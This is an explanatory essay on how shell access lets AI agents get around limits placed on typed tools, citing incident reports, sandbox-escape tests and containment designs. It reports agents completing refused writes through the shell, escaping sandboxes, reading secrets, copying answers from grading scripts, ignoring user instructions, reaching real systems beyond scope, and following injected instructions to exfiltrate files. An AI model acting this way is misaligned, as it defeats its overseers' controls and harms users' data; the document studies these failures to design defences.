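An agent that can run code can write tools it lacks. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that 46% of the knowledge workers who use Codex have it write code in a given week. Most of them probably don't think of themselves as programmers. For example, Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor, has Codex write scripts that update assignments and calendars in the university's course software. Inoue estimates this saves four to five hours a week. Another user, Luke Xing, built a desktop app that adjusts sound to compensate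 for hearing loss in one ear.

OpenAI selected these stories to promote its product, and it doesn't report how many such tools failed or how long people kept using them. Public code gives some independent evidence that agents now write tools on a large scale. Stein searched the records of MCP servers for traces of AI coding agents, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author or a configuration file for an agent. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share may be higher, because code that a developer copies from a chat window leaves no trace.

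Most of this rise probably comes from programmers adopting coding agents for all their work. The rise also weakens the case for general tools in one respect. If an agent can draft an MCP server quickly, a catalog takes much less work to write and maintain. The accounting company could have a coding agent write a tool for finding late payers, review it, and add it to the catalog. The programmer's agent would need a shell for this, but the agent that deals with customers would not.

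Stein writes that self-written tools could increase the supply of public ones, because making a tool takes less human effort, or reduce it, because agents make what they need on the spot and never publish it. So far the supply has grown, from about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

Reusing self-written tools has shown less benefit. In Mak and colleagues' office tasks, agents that could save scripts for later scored no higher than those that could not. The tasks may have had too little in common, or the models may have found it just as easy to write a new script each time.

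### Competition between vendors

A company that leaves the general tool out of its product risks losing customers to one that includes it. Gwern made a more general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, before today's agents existed. A "tool AI" here is a system that only gives answers and leaves people to act on them, so it has little to do with typed tools. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea in the early 2010s, gave the example of Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He hoped that advanced AI in this form could be as useful as a system that acts by itself, and much safer.

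Gwern expects people to choose systems that act, partly because the human becomes the bottleneck. If human decisions take up a share $h$ of the time a process needs, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most

$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{h}$$

times as fast. If a person who supervises a trading program accounts for half of the delay, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The faster the program becomes, the more the company gains by removing the person.

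The argument also compares what the two systems can do. A system that can act can also refrain from acting and work just like a tool AI, so it should do at least as well on any task, and better wherever acting helps. The same reasoning applies to an agent's tools, so a vendor that offers only a catalog can at best match one that also offers a shell. An agent with both can ignore the shell, so it should complete every task that the catalog alone allows, plus some others.

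This holds only if the agent can tell when an extra option is useful. Gwern makes a similar assumption, that the system has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Real models sometimes use an extra option badly, as they did with SWE-agent's one-at-a-time search. The comparison also counts only completed tasks, not damage. An agent may never need the shell for its work, but an attacker could still make it use the shell by hiding an instruction in an invoice.

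OpenClaw shows how strong the demand for general tools can be. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs in the background on the user's machine, wakes up at regular intervals and takes requests through messaging apps. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* describes how it can read files, run shell commands, send email and operate the browser, and reports that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, within 72 hours. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors on February 15, less than three months after the first commit. By August 26 it had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

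Kahn describes a rush among larger companies after OpenClaw became popular. In late February, Perplexity released Computer, an agent that runs in the cloud and coordinates 19 models. Microsoft launched a similar product, Copilot Tasks, and OpenAI hired Steinberger. Users had meanwhile reported data breaches through prompt injection, and cases in which OpenClaw deleted email accounts without being asked. Sottiaux called OpenClaw "a magical experience" but said that not everyone should run it unchecked, and that OpenAI wanted to offer something like it with better safeguards.

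The clearest sign of competitive pressure comes from OpenClaw's maintainers. GitHub reports that users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on what the agent could access, but loosening them risked security incidents. A vendor that sets strict defaults gets complaints immediately, while the benefit is the absence of an incident.

The evidence that vendors lose customers this way is still indirect. Anyone can star a program without using it, so stars don't measure how many people use it. Cowork appeared about two weeks before OpenClaw became popular, and Anthropic attributes it to what users were already doing with Claude Code. Codex's weekly users more than tripled after OpenAI released a better model in February, which suggests that the model matters at least as much as the choice of tools.

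A vendor can compete without offering unlimited access. Cowork can access only the folders and connectors the user selects, and Copilot Studio runs each task in a sandbox. These products compete on how much the agent can express in code, but they give it less access than OpenClaw does. Microsoft (2026) also offers developers GitHub Copilot's harness to run their own agents, so a company can now get a general agent without building one.

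### Is it only programmers?

A simpler explanation for the trend might be that programmers, who already work in a terminal, were the first to use agents in large numbers. Stein attributed 90% of downloads to servers mainly for software development and other IT work. If general tools are popular because programmers like them, the trend should weaken as people in other professions start using agents.

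One of the tools behind the rise in browser control is Microsoft's server for Playwright, a program developers commonly use to test websites. Many of the server's downloads may come from programmers checking their own pages rather than from people who want an agent to book a flight.

But the 90% overstates the share of software work. The share is 80% in Smithery's records, which include remote servers. Stein's comparison with other data shows a larger gap, with computer and mathematical occupations accounting for 92% of MCP downloads but only 52% of the use of Anthropic's API in November 2025. The labels also describe the server rather than the job, so someone who installs a browser server to compare insurance prices probably counts as a software user. General-purpose servers make up 45% of all downloads, and only 8% of downloads fall outside the computer category, so at least four fifths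 of general-purpose downloads must be labeled as computer work.

Codex is a better test because OpenAI offers the same general agent to everyone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI staff, used automated classifiers to sort Codex users by what they asked for. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with faster growth among people who mainly do other work than among developers. Among users with personal accounts, the number of non-developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the wider shift to the start of 2026, when ordinary users began to let agents manage calendars, control browsers and run scripts.

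The growth started from a small base, and knowledge workers were still only about 20% of Codex users in June. Software tasks remained the largest category in every group that Johnston and colleagues studied. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks. In companies outside OpenAI, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their output tokens through Codex rather than ChatGPT, compared with 1.9% for the average person in a legal role.

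OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026, but it produced about 20% of their output by early April and about 75% a month later. These employees had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who built the product, so adoption at other companies may differ. Still, lawyers and recruiters adopted a coding harness once it suited their work, which suggests that such tools are useful to more than programmers.

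Use by programmers therefore explains much of the current volume and why the general tool is so often a shell, but not why vendors keep adapting coding agents for other people or why those people adopt them.

### Where typed tools hold

Typed tools remain common where a single wrong action is expensive. Stein found that the number of MCP servers that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold growth in public tools overall. PayPal and Stripe are among the companies that publish official servers.

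Payments suit a typed tool because the harness or the payment provider can check their few fields, such as the amount and the recipient, against a limit or an approved list. Stein points out that the risks of a cryptocurrency transfer tool are clear, while a browser can use the same action to download a file the user needs or malware. Someone reviewing browser actions has to work out the purpose of each click, which becomes tiring when there are hundreds.

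A narrow payment tool can still do serious harm. Some of the servers send cryptocurrency directly, without a payment company and with little chance of reversing a mistake. Stein studied them as part of a trial with British financial authorities, who wanted early signs of agents making payments by themselves. A regulator can count such tools because their definitions show what they are for, but it has no similar way to count payments that an agent makes by clicking through a bank's website.

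In other regulated fields, public tools tend to support the less critical parts of a job. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. Companies may have more powerful tools that they don't publish, but a survey that Stein cites also suggests that companies deploying agents are cautious. It found that 68% restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

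Gwern expected such exceptions, writing that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of autonomous systems, "but the pressure will always be there". Copilot Studio suggests how the two kinds of tool may be used together. Microsoft's example for the coding harness is an accounts payable agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and sends exceptions to a person for approval. Developers can also give such an agent workflows, which are fixed sequences of steps, as tools. The agent can then use code to read invoices in any format and a workflow to handle the payment the same way every time.

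## How a general tool undoes limits placed on the other tools

A fixed payment workflow limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to pay. If the agent also controls a browser with an accountant's bank login, it can make the same payment there and skip the workflow's checks. Whether a limit on one tool holds therefore depends on the agent's other tools.

### What an agent loses with a tool

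Let $R(t)$ be the reach of a tool $t$, written as the set of things an agent can do through it. If a company removes $t$, the agent loses only

$$R(t) \setminus \bigcup_{s \neq t} R(s)$$

which is the part of the tool's reach that no remaining tool covers. Suppose the accounting agent has three tools:

| Tool | Reach |
|---|---|
| File tool | Read invoices, change invoices |
| Mail tool | Send email |
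| Shell | Read invoices, change invoices, read the payroll |

The shell runs under the same user account as the file tool, so it can open every file that the file tool can. The company removes the file tool because it is worried about altered invoices. Both items in that tool's row also appear in the shell's row, so the agent can still do everything it could before. Making the file tool read-only would not have helped either.

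Removing the mail tool stops the agent from emailing customers as long as the shell has no other route to a mail server. If someone later installs a mail program on the machine, the agent can email customers again through the shell, even though the company's list of approved tools hasn't changed. A cap of ten emails per task would fail in the same way if the harness enforced it only on the mail tool.

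The sets don't include what tools can do in combination. Neither reading the payroll nor sending email leaks anything by itself, but an agent that can do both can email the payroll to a stranger. Removing the mail tool would also prevent that. Removing the file tool would still achieve nothing, because the shell can replace it in any combination.

The sets also describe what an agent can do, not how likely it is to do it. An agent whose file tool refuses a write may report the problem and stop, so a redundant restriction can still make some accidents rarer. The restriction may be worth having for that reason, but a company shouldn't rely on it to limit what the agent can do.

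A shell does not undo every restriction. If the key for making payments is stored on a remote server and the shell has no copy of it, the shell cannot make payments, so a cap on the payment tool still holds. The overlap in the table exists because the tools share a user account.

### Authority that comes with the account

Ambient authority is a security term for permission that a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone granting it for the current task. When a person opens a letter in a text editor, the editor could also open that person's tax returns. This rarely causes trouble, because the editor's maker decided in advance what the program does. A shell has the same permissions, but when an agent uses it, the model's output determines what it does with them at each step.

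*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, and the title refers to model output running with the user's full authority by default. In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, one program could read secrets, such as API keys, from the settings of another program that the same user was running. When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the secret in all five runs with Codex CLI and four of five with Claude Code, but masked it every time with Gemini CLI.

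Delegating work to a second agent didn't reduce write access. In all 45 runs, the second agent could write outside the project folder exactly when the first agent could.

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how such authority can end up serving the wrong person, a problem he called the confused deputy. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file in that same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the company's billing records.

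Li and colleagues point out that prompt injection is the same problem. A customer who hides an instruction in an invoice has no access to the company's computers, but the agent that reads the invoice does. If that agent has a shell, the customer may be able to use everything in the accountant's account.

### Anderson's three requirements

James P. Anderson wrote a study for the US Air Force in 1972 that is still the usual starting point for judging such protections. It calls the mechanism that checks each attempt to use a resource a reference monitor, and sets three requirements for it:

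- It must be non-bypassable, so that every relevant access goes through the check.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs under its control can't change it.
- It must be verifiable, which means small and simple enough for people to show that it is correct.

A path check inside a file tool can be correct and still fail the requirement that nothing bypass it, because the shell opens files without calling that tool. A hook, which is code that inspects tool calls before the harness runs them, can do better. But Li and colleagues stress that even a check outside the model is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers".

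A rule written into the prompt meets none of the requirements. The model may not follow it, text from a file or web page may override it, and nobody can prove in advance how a neural network will respond.

In the mode that skips approval prompts, all three agents could also tamper with their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could do so even in a mode meant to approve only edits. The tests did not show that the products then adopt the new settings.

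Li and colleagues looked for counterparts in coding agents to 116 operating system mechanisms. They classed 26 as degraded, meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypasses. They consider this the most dangerous class, "because the system appears protected". They based 84 of the 116 classifications on their own reading of documentation and design, not on a test or published result, so the total is an informed judgment.

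### What 290 reports of damage show

To study what happens to users' files in practice, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues made up 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They counted 158 reports of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 flaws with no demonstrated harm.

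They then assigned causes, and one report could have several. These are some of the main ones:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted | 130 |
| A fixed policy was too permissive or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| The shell got around a rule on the built-in tools | 77 |
| A filter on shell commands misjudged what a command would do | 52 |
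| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed | 41 |
| The model ignored an instruction | 38 |
| The approval prompt didn't make the effect clear | 31 |
| An instruction had dropped out of the model's context | 28 |
| The model followed a prompt injection | 21 |

The 77 shell cases make up 27% of all the reports and about half of the 147 in which a harness's guardrails failed. In these cases, the harness blocked the built-in tool from reading, writing or deleting a file, but the agent could do the same thing with an ordinary shell command.

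Harnesses try to close this gap with filters that match dangerous patterns in a command's text. Codex CLI has 120 such rules, VS Code Copilot has 122, and OpenCode has 10. But many different commands can have the same effect, so a filter that blocks one way of deleting a file leaves others open. Filters can also misjudge a command because it may be harmless with some arguments but overwrite a file with others.

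Of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss.

The study doesn't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a problem. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Gemini CLI for 32, but these counts may reflect the products' numbers of users and public issue trackers more than their safety. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work. Other readers might divide the causes differently. The 77 also include flaws that someone noticed before any harm occurred. The reports do show that this gap exists in widely used products and that users run into it.

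### A refused write, completed through the shell

The reports show only what people noticed afterwards, but Li and colleagues set up the situation deliberately in October 2026. They installed Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers with no internet access and connected all three to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. After each run they inspected the container, so the result didn't depend on whether a tool reported success.

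The researchers used two kinds of run. In a scripted run, a fixed script issues the tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the harness blocks an action whatever a model would choose. In the other kind, the real model decides what to do, and the researchers ran each of these tests five times. One test was to write a file outside the project folder, and another was to contact an internal address, such as a company server that outsiders can't reach.

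| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses to write outside the project | No | No | Yes |
| Shell can write to the same place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in web tool checks the address | Yes | No such tool | Yes |
| Shell can contact the internal address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real model contacted the internal address | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The two rows on writing files describe the mode that skips approval prompts. In their stricter modes, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox and Claude Code asks the user first, so the gap depends partly on the settings. Gemini CLI's file tool still enforced its limits with approvals switched off, so it was a good test of what a model does after a refusal.

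In all five runs with the real model, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the file through Gemini CLI's shell, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the write. The file tool's rule did not affect the remaining run.

Five runs are enough to prove that this can happen, but not to measure how often. If all $n$ runs have the same outcome, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval that Li and colleagues used is

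$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{5}{8.84} \approx 0.57$$

The true rate under these conditions could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 100%. For the four runs with a refusal, the same method gives a range of 38% to 96%. The experiment also covered only one model, one task, and particular versions of the products. The file was harmless, so the results don't show whether the model would have bypassed a rule that protected something valuable.

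The same model never tried to reach the internal address in five runs with Claude Code, but reached it in every run with Codex CLI. This is probably because Codex CLI has no built-in tool for fetching web pages, so the model used the shell. However, the products' instructions and tool descriptions also differ, and the researchers didn't test these factors separately. The model could have reached the address with Claude Code too, since the scripted run had already done so through the shell.

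### Shortcuts that spoil a measurement

An agent can also use a shell to defeat the purpose of a task without violating any file restriction. In the office experiments described earlier, Mak and colleagues noticed two such shortcuts during development. Some shell agents found the benchmark's public code repository and took answers from the grading scripts. Others, which were supposed to ask a simulated coworker for information, instead read the files that defined what the coworker knew.

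For the runs they reported, the researchers blocked network access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' information. Both measures work whatever command the agent tries, whereas an instruction not to look at the answers would have left the files accessible.

Without those precautions, the comparison would have exaggerated the shell's lead over typed tools. Only the shell agents could have copied from the grading scripts, which lay outside the typed catalog. Mak and colleagues don't report how often agents took such shortcuts, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Other comparisons of interfaces need the same precautions, especially when the grading material is public.

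A company can be misled in the same way. Suppose an agent must get a manager's approval code before it issues a large refund, but the agent can use its shell to read the manager's mailbox. If it finds an old code there and enters it, the refund form would look complete and pass a test that checks only the form, even though no manager had reviewed the refund.

### Why an agent goes around a limit

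When a tool rejects a request and the agent then does the job with a shell, there are at least three possible explanations, and the record may look the same for all of them.

The agent may be working around an obstacle in good faith, because an error from a file tool doesn't always make clear whether the tool is broken, lacks a feature or is enforcing a rule. Programming often involves trying another method when one fails, and a coding agent that gave up at every error would be of little use. The harness may even encourage workarounds. Li and colleagues saw Claude Code's permission monitor, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, wrongly block work on a harmless test file and tell the agent that it could try another tool.

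An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context window. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harness had dropped the user's instruction when it shortened a long session to save room.

In other cases the agent knows the rule and pursues its goal anyway. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of ignored instructions. One agent explained afterwards that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. Such explanations are weak evidence, since a model may produce a plausible reason unrelated to its behaviour. But Anthropic described a similar pattern in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, though it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

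With prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that the agent may follow as if they were legitimate. If one tool blocks the attacker's task, the agent may look for another route as diligently as it would for its user.

A clear message that an action is forbidden helps an agent that has misunderstood an error, and training may help with a model that breaks the rule to finish the task. Neither reliably stops an attacker who can keep rewriting the text the agent reads. A check that covers every route to the file works in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on why the agent tries to open it.

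Many of the 290 reports involve no attempt to get around a limit. One agent, asked to find a file in a project, searched the user's entire home directory. Another wiped a whole drive because of misplaced quotation marks in a command. Broad access makes simple mistakes like these more harmful.

### How often models step outside their limits

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published by Anthropic, has the most detailed figures on this. It describes a test that gives Claude models routine jobs inside sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, where something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help to finish the job. The test measures what a model does when it can get around a limit. That is closely related to the effect described here, though the test doesn't compare a shell with a file tool.

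*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the researchers built 26 weak sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some task descriptions create urgency or include a request to search for something, but none includes an instruction to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

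The results depend heavily on whether one counts a model trying to reach something outside, using it, or using it without a reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed to. The table combines the Siren results with figures for Anthropic's new models that Pogorelec (2026) covered two weeks earlier in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Model | Used files or credentials from outside | Used outside resources without authorisation |
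|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last column covers the whole 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2, as *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also reports. The two columns probably differ because the right-hand one counts only the more serious cases, though the scenarios may also have changed. On either measure, the rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

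The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they were much more restrained about what they did next. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training on boundaries may have contributed to this restraint, along with other factors they haven't identified.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated the restrictions and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. This suggests that many of the attempts were good-faith workarounds, since stating the rules would have had little effect on a model that pursued the task regardless of them.

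Scenarios built to tempt a model are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card covering Mythos 5.1 that one group of unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. These actions served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model. The system card also says that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

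Models seem to use configuration mistakes more often than they break through barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations. In runs inside the company's own sandbox software, the review found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

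An agent can affect real systems when a gap in its limits leads to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later scan of about 481 million found no other case as severe.

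False information about the network can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The institute had given the model far more access than the exercise needed, so only the model's judgment could keep it within the intended scope.

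### Would better models make the gap harmless?

If the rate can fall from 39% to 3.1% between two versions of a model, perhaps companies should wait for better models instead of rebuilding their controls. OpenAI's tests of risky computer tasks showed a similar improvement. Companies also trust accountants with access they could abuse, and most accountants don't.

This position is reasonable for work with low stakes and no hostile input. If an agent sorts copies of old invoices and normally stops when a tool refuses, the remaining risk may not justify much engineering. The models have improved a lot, and that improvement protects users whose software has undiscovered holes.

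But a low rate per situation can still produce frequent failures. If a model misuses an opening with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one misuse in $n$ independent situations is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At a rate of 3.1% per situation, the chance of at least one occurrence reaches about 50% after 22 situations. At 0.6%, it takes about 115. Real situations will seldom be as tempting as the ones in the test, so these numbers don't predict what a company will see, but they show how quickly a small risk adds up when thousands of agents work all day. A human accountant has fewer opportunities, and companies that trust their accountants still often require a second signature on large payments.

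An average also means little when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker needs only one case of misbehavior that they can find and repeat. Better models may be harder to fool, but a test of routine jobs with no attacker doesn't measure that.

Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an automated audit from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. The audit is separate from the Siren test, so the 3.1% may be accurate. But if a model is more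 careful when it suspects a test, its rate in real use would be higher.

The harness also matters, since GPT-6.1 Sol behaved so differently in Codex CLI and Claude Code. A company that tests a model in one product can't assume the result applies when it deploys the model in another. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, instructions or tools.

Some failures have little to do with a model's intentions. A model can't follow an instruction that has dropped out of its context window, and Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone can't solve this problem.

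The failures that remain also become more harmful as models become more capable. O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect more capable models to be better at finding ways out of a sandbox and able to take more serious actions once outside. For example, a strong model may discover, while looking for something else, that an old login on the machine opens a company's payroll system, though a weaker model might never find this out. The company then depends on the model not to use the login. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that better prompts and its other measures can't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and repairing its holes.

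## Setting limits beneath the general tool

When an agent reads a payroll file, the operating system has to open it, whether the request comes from a file tool, the `cat` command or a Python script. Emails and web requests leave through the machine's network connection, and every change to an invoice is made through a login to the accounting service. A limit at one of these points covers every tool that depends on it, including programs the agent hasn't written yet, so it can meet Anderson's requirement that nothing bypass the check.

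Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from restricting what it can do. Coding agents have relied heavily on supervision.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer. Claude Code launched with a simple version in which the agent could read files freely but needed permission to write files, run shell commands or use the network. The prompts cover the shell as well as the typed tools, and an attentive user can stop any command that looks wrong. But they constantly interrupt the user, and an agent that has to wait for answers can't work unattended.

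Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands.

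To test this, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Also, Anthropic published the study to justify moving away from manual approval.

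Many users switch off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a standing permission for some shell commands. Many of these permissions cover any Python program, which makes them almost as broad as allowing everything.

Even an attentive user sees only the command, not what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex CLI wrapped simple file operations in scripts of up to 330 characters, which few people would check line by line.

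Anthropic's alternative is a second model that reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. It therefore lowers the risk without setting a firm limit.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox enforces its limits through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file. With Landlock, a Linux feature, the harness tells the kernel which folders a command may use before the command starts. The kernel then blocks access to all other folders, both for the command and for any program it starts. Bubblewrap and Docker give the command its own view of the file system, which doesn't include the other folders. Either way, if the payroll is outside the permitted folders, the agent can't open it with `cat`, Python or anything else in the sandbox.

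In spring 2026, the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared had very different defaults:

| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands | Built-in file tools outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Only if the user turns it on | Ask the user |
| Codex CLI | On, but can fall back to running without it | Ask before reading, refuse to write |
| OpenCode | None | Ask the user |
| Gemini CLI | Only if the user turns it on | Refuse |
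| Cursor | On, but can fall back to running without it | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Only if the user turns it on | Refuse |

Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had the strictest rules for their built-in tools, but neither sandboxed the shell by default, so a shell command could bypass those rules unless a filter or the user stopped it.

Vendors hesitate to make sandboxes mandatory because real work often needs files or hardware outside the project. Programs read settings from the user's home folder, package managers write to shared folders, and some tests need the graphics processor. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites and project builds. Bubblewrap and Docker set which folders a program can see when it launches, and a program under Landlock can give up permissions but cannot regain them. Someone therefore has to predict what a task will need before it starts,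 or restart it with different settings.

When a command fails in the sandbox, Codex CLI and Cursor ask the user whether to run it again without the sandbox. If the user agrees, the command runs with the user's full permissions. Frequent requests can bring back approval fatigue, and the user may disable the sandbox altogether. But a sandbox that fits the work removes many prompts, because the agent needs no permission for actions within its limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

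A sandbox does little to protect what is inside it. The agent can still delete the project's files and leak any password the user has made available there. Anthropic explains that file limits and network limits also depend on each other. An agent that can read a secret key can send it to a stranger unless its network access is limited. Without file limits, the agent may be able to escape the sandbox by changing certain files, and then reach the network.

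Anthropic chose a stricter design for Cowork, its agent for office workers. The company didn't expect these users to judge shell commands, so the limits don't depend on approvals. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions.

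The virtual machine also has drawbacks. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside it, and in the first version, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic has since moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, because some of them need to reach other programs on the computer. The virtual machine therefore doesn't restrict local MCP servers, and whoever installs one has to trust it like any other software.

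The limits also have to be in place before the agent opens anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to it. In one, the project's settings file contained a hook, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by reading such settings only after the user agrees.

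### Outgoing connections

A company can control an agent's network access by routing all its traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards only requests to approved addresses. This stops the agent from sending data to an unapproved server, whichever tool it uses.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One of the steps was to read a file of cloud access keys and send its contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, nothing about it looked suspicious. A proxy would have blocked the transfer, and a file limit would have kept the agent from reading the keys.

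But an approved address can also receive stolen data. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's file storage service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy let the data through because the address was permitted.

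Anthropic's proxy now also checks the key and accepts only the one issued for that session. The company concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. For instance, if the invoice agent is allowed to contact the mail server, a rule about addresses won't stop it from emailing the payroll to a stranger.

The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. An agent that needs a new software library or an unfamiliar website has to wait until someone adds its address to the allowed list. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason.

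### Credentials and accounts

A service can enforce limits itself if the agent has its own login. In the shell version of the invoice job, the accounts were in a single database file, which the company could only make readable or writable as a whole. On a database server, it could create a separate account for the agent:

```sql
CREATE ROLE invoice_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON invoices, customers TO invoice_agent;
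```

The agent can now read these two tables with any query. If it tries to mark an invoice as paid, the server rejects the command, whether it comes from a shell, a Python program or the `query_database` tool. The limit holds as long as the agent can't find a more powerful login on the machine. Anthropic writes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can change live data.

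The same approach can restore the cap of ten emails. A mail server can limit the agent's account to ten messages a day or reject any recipient who isn't a customer, and these limits apply whether the agent sends mail from the shell or through the mail tool.

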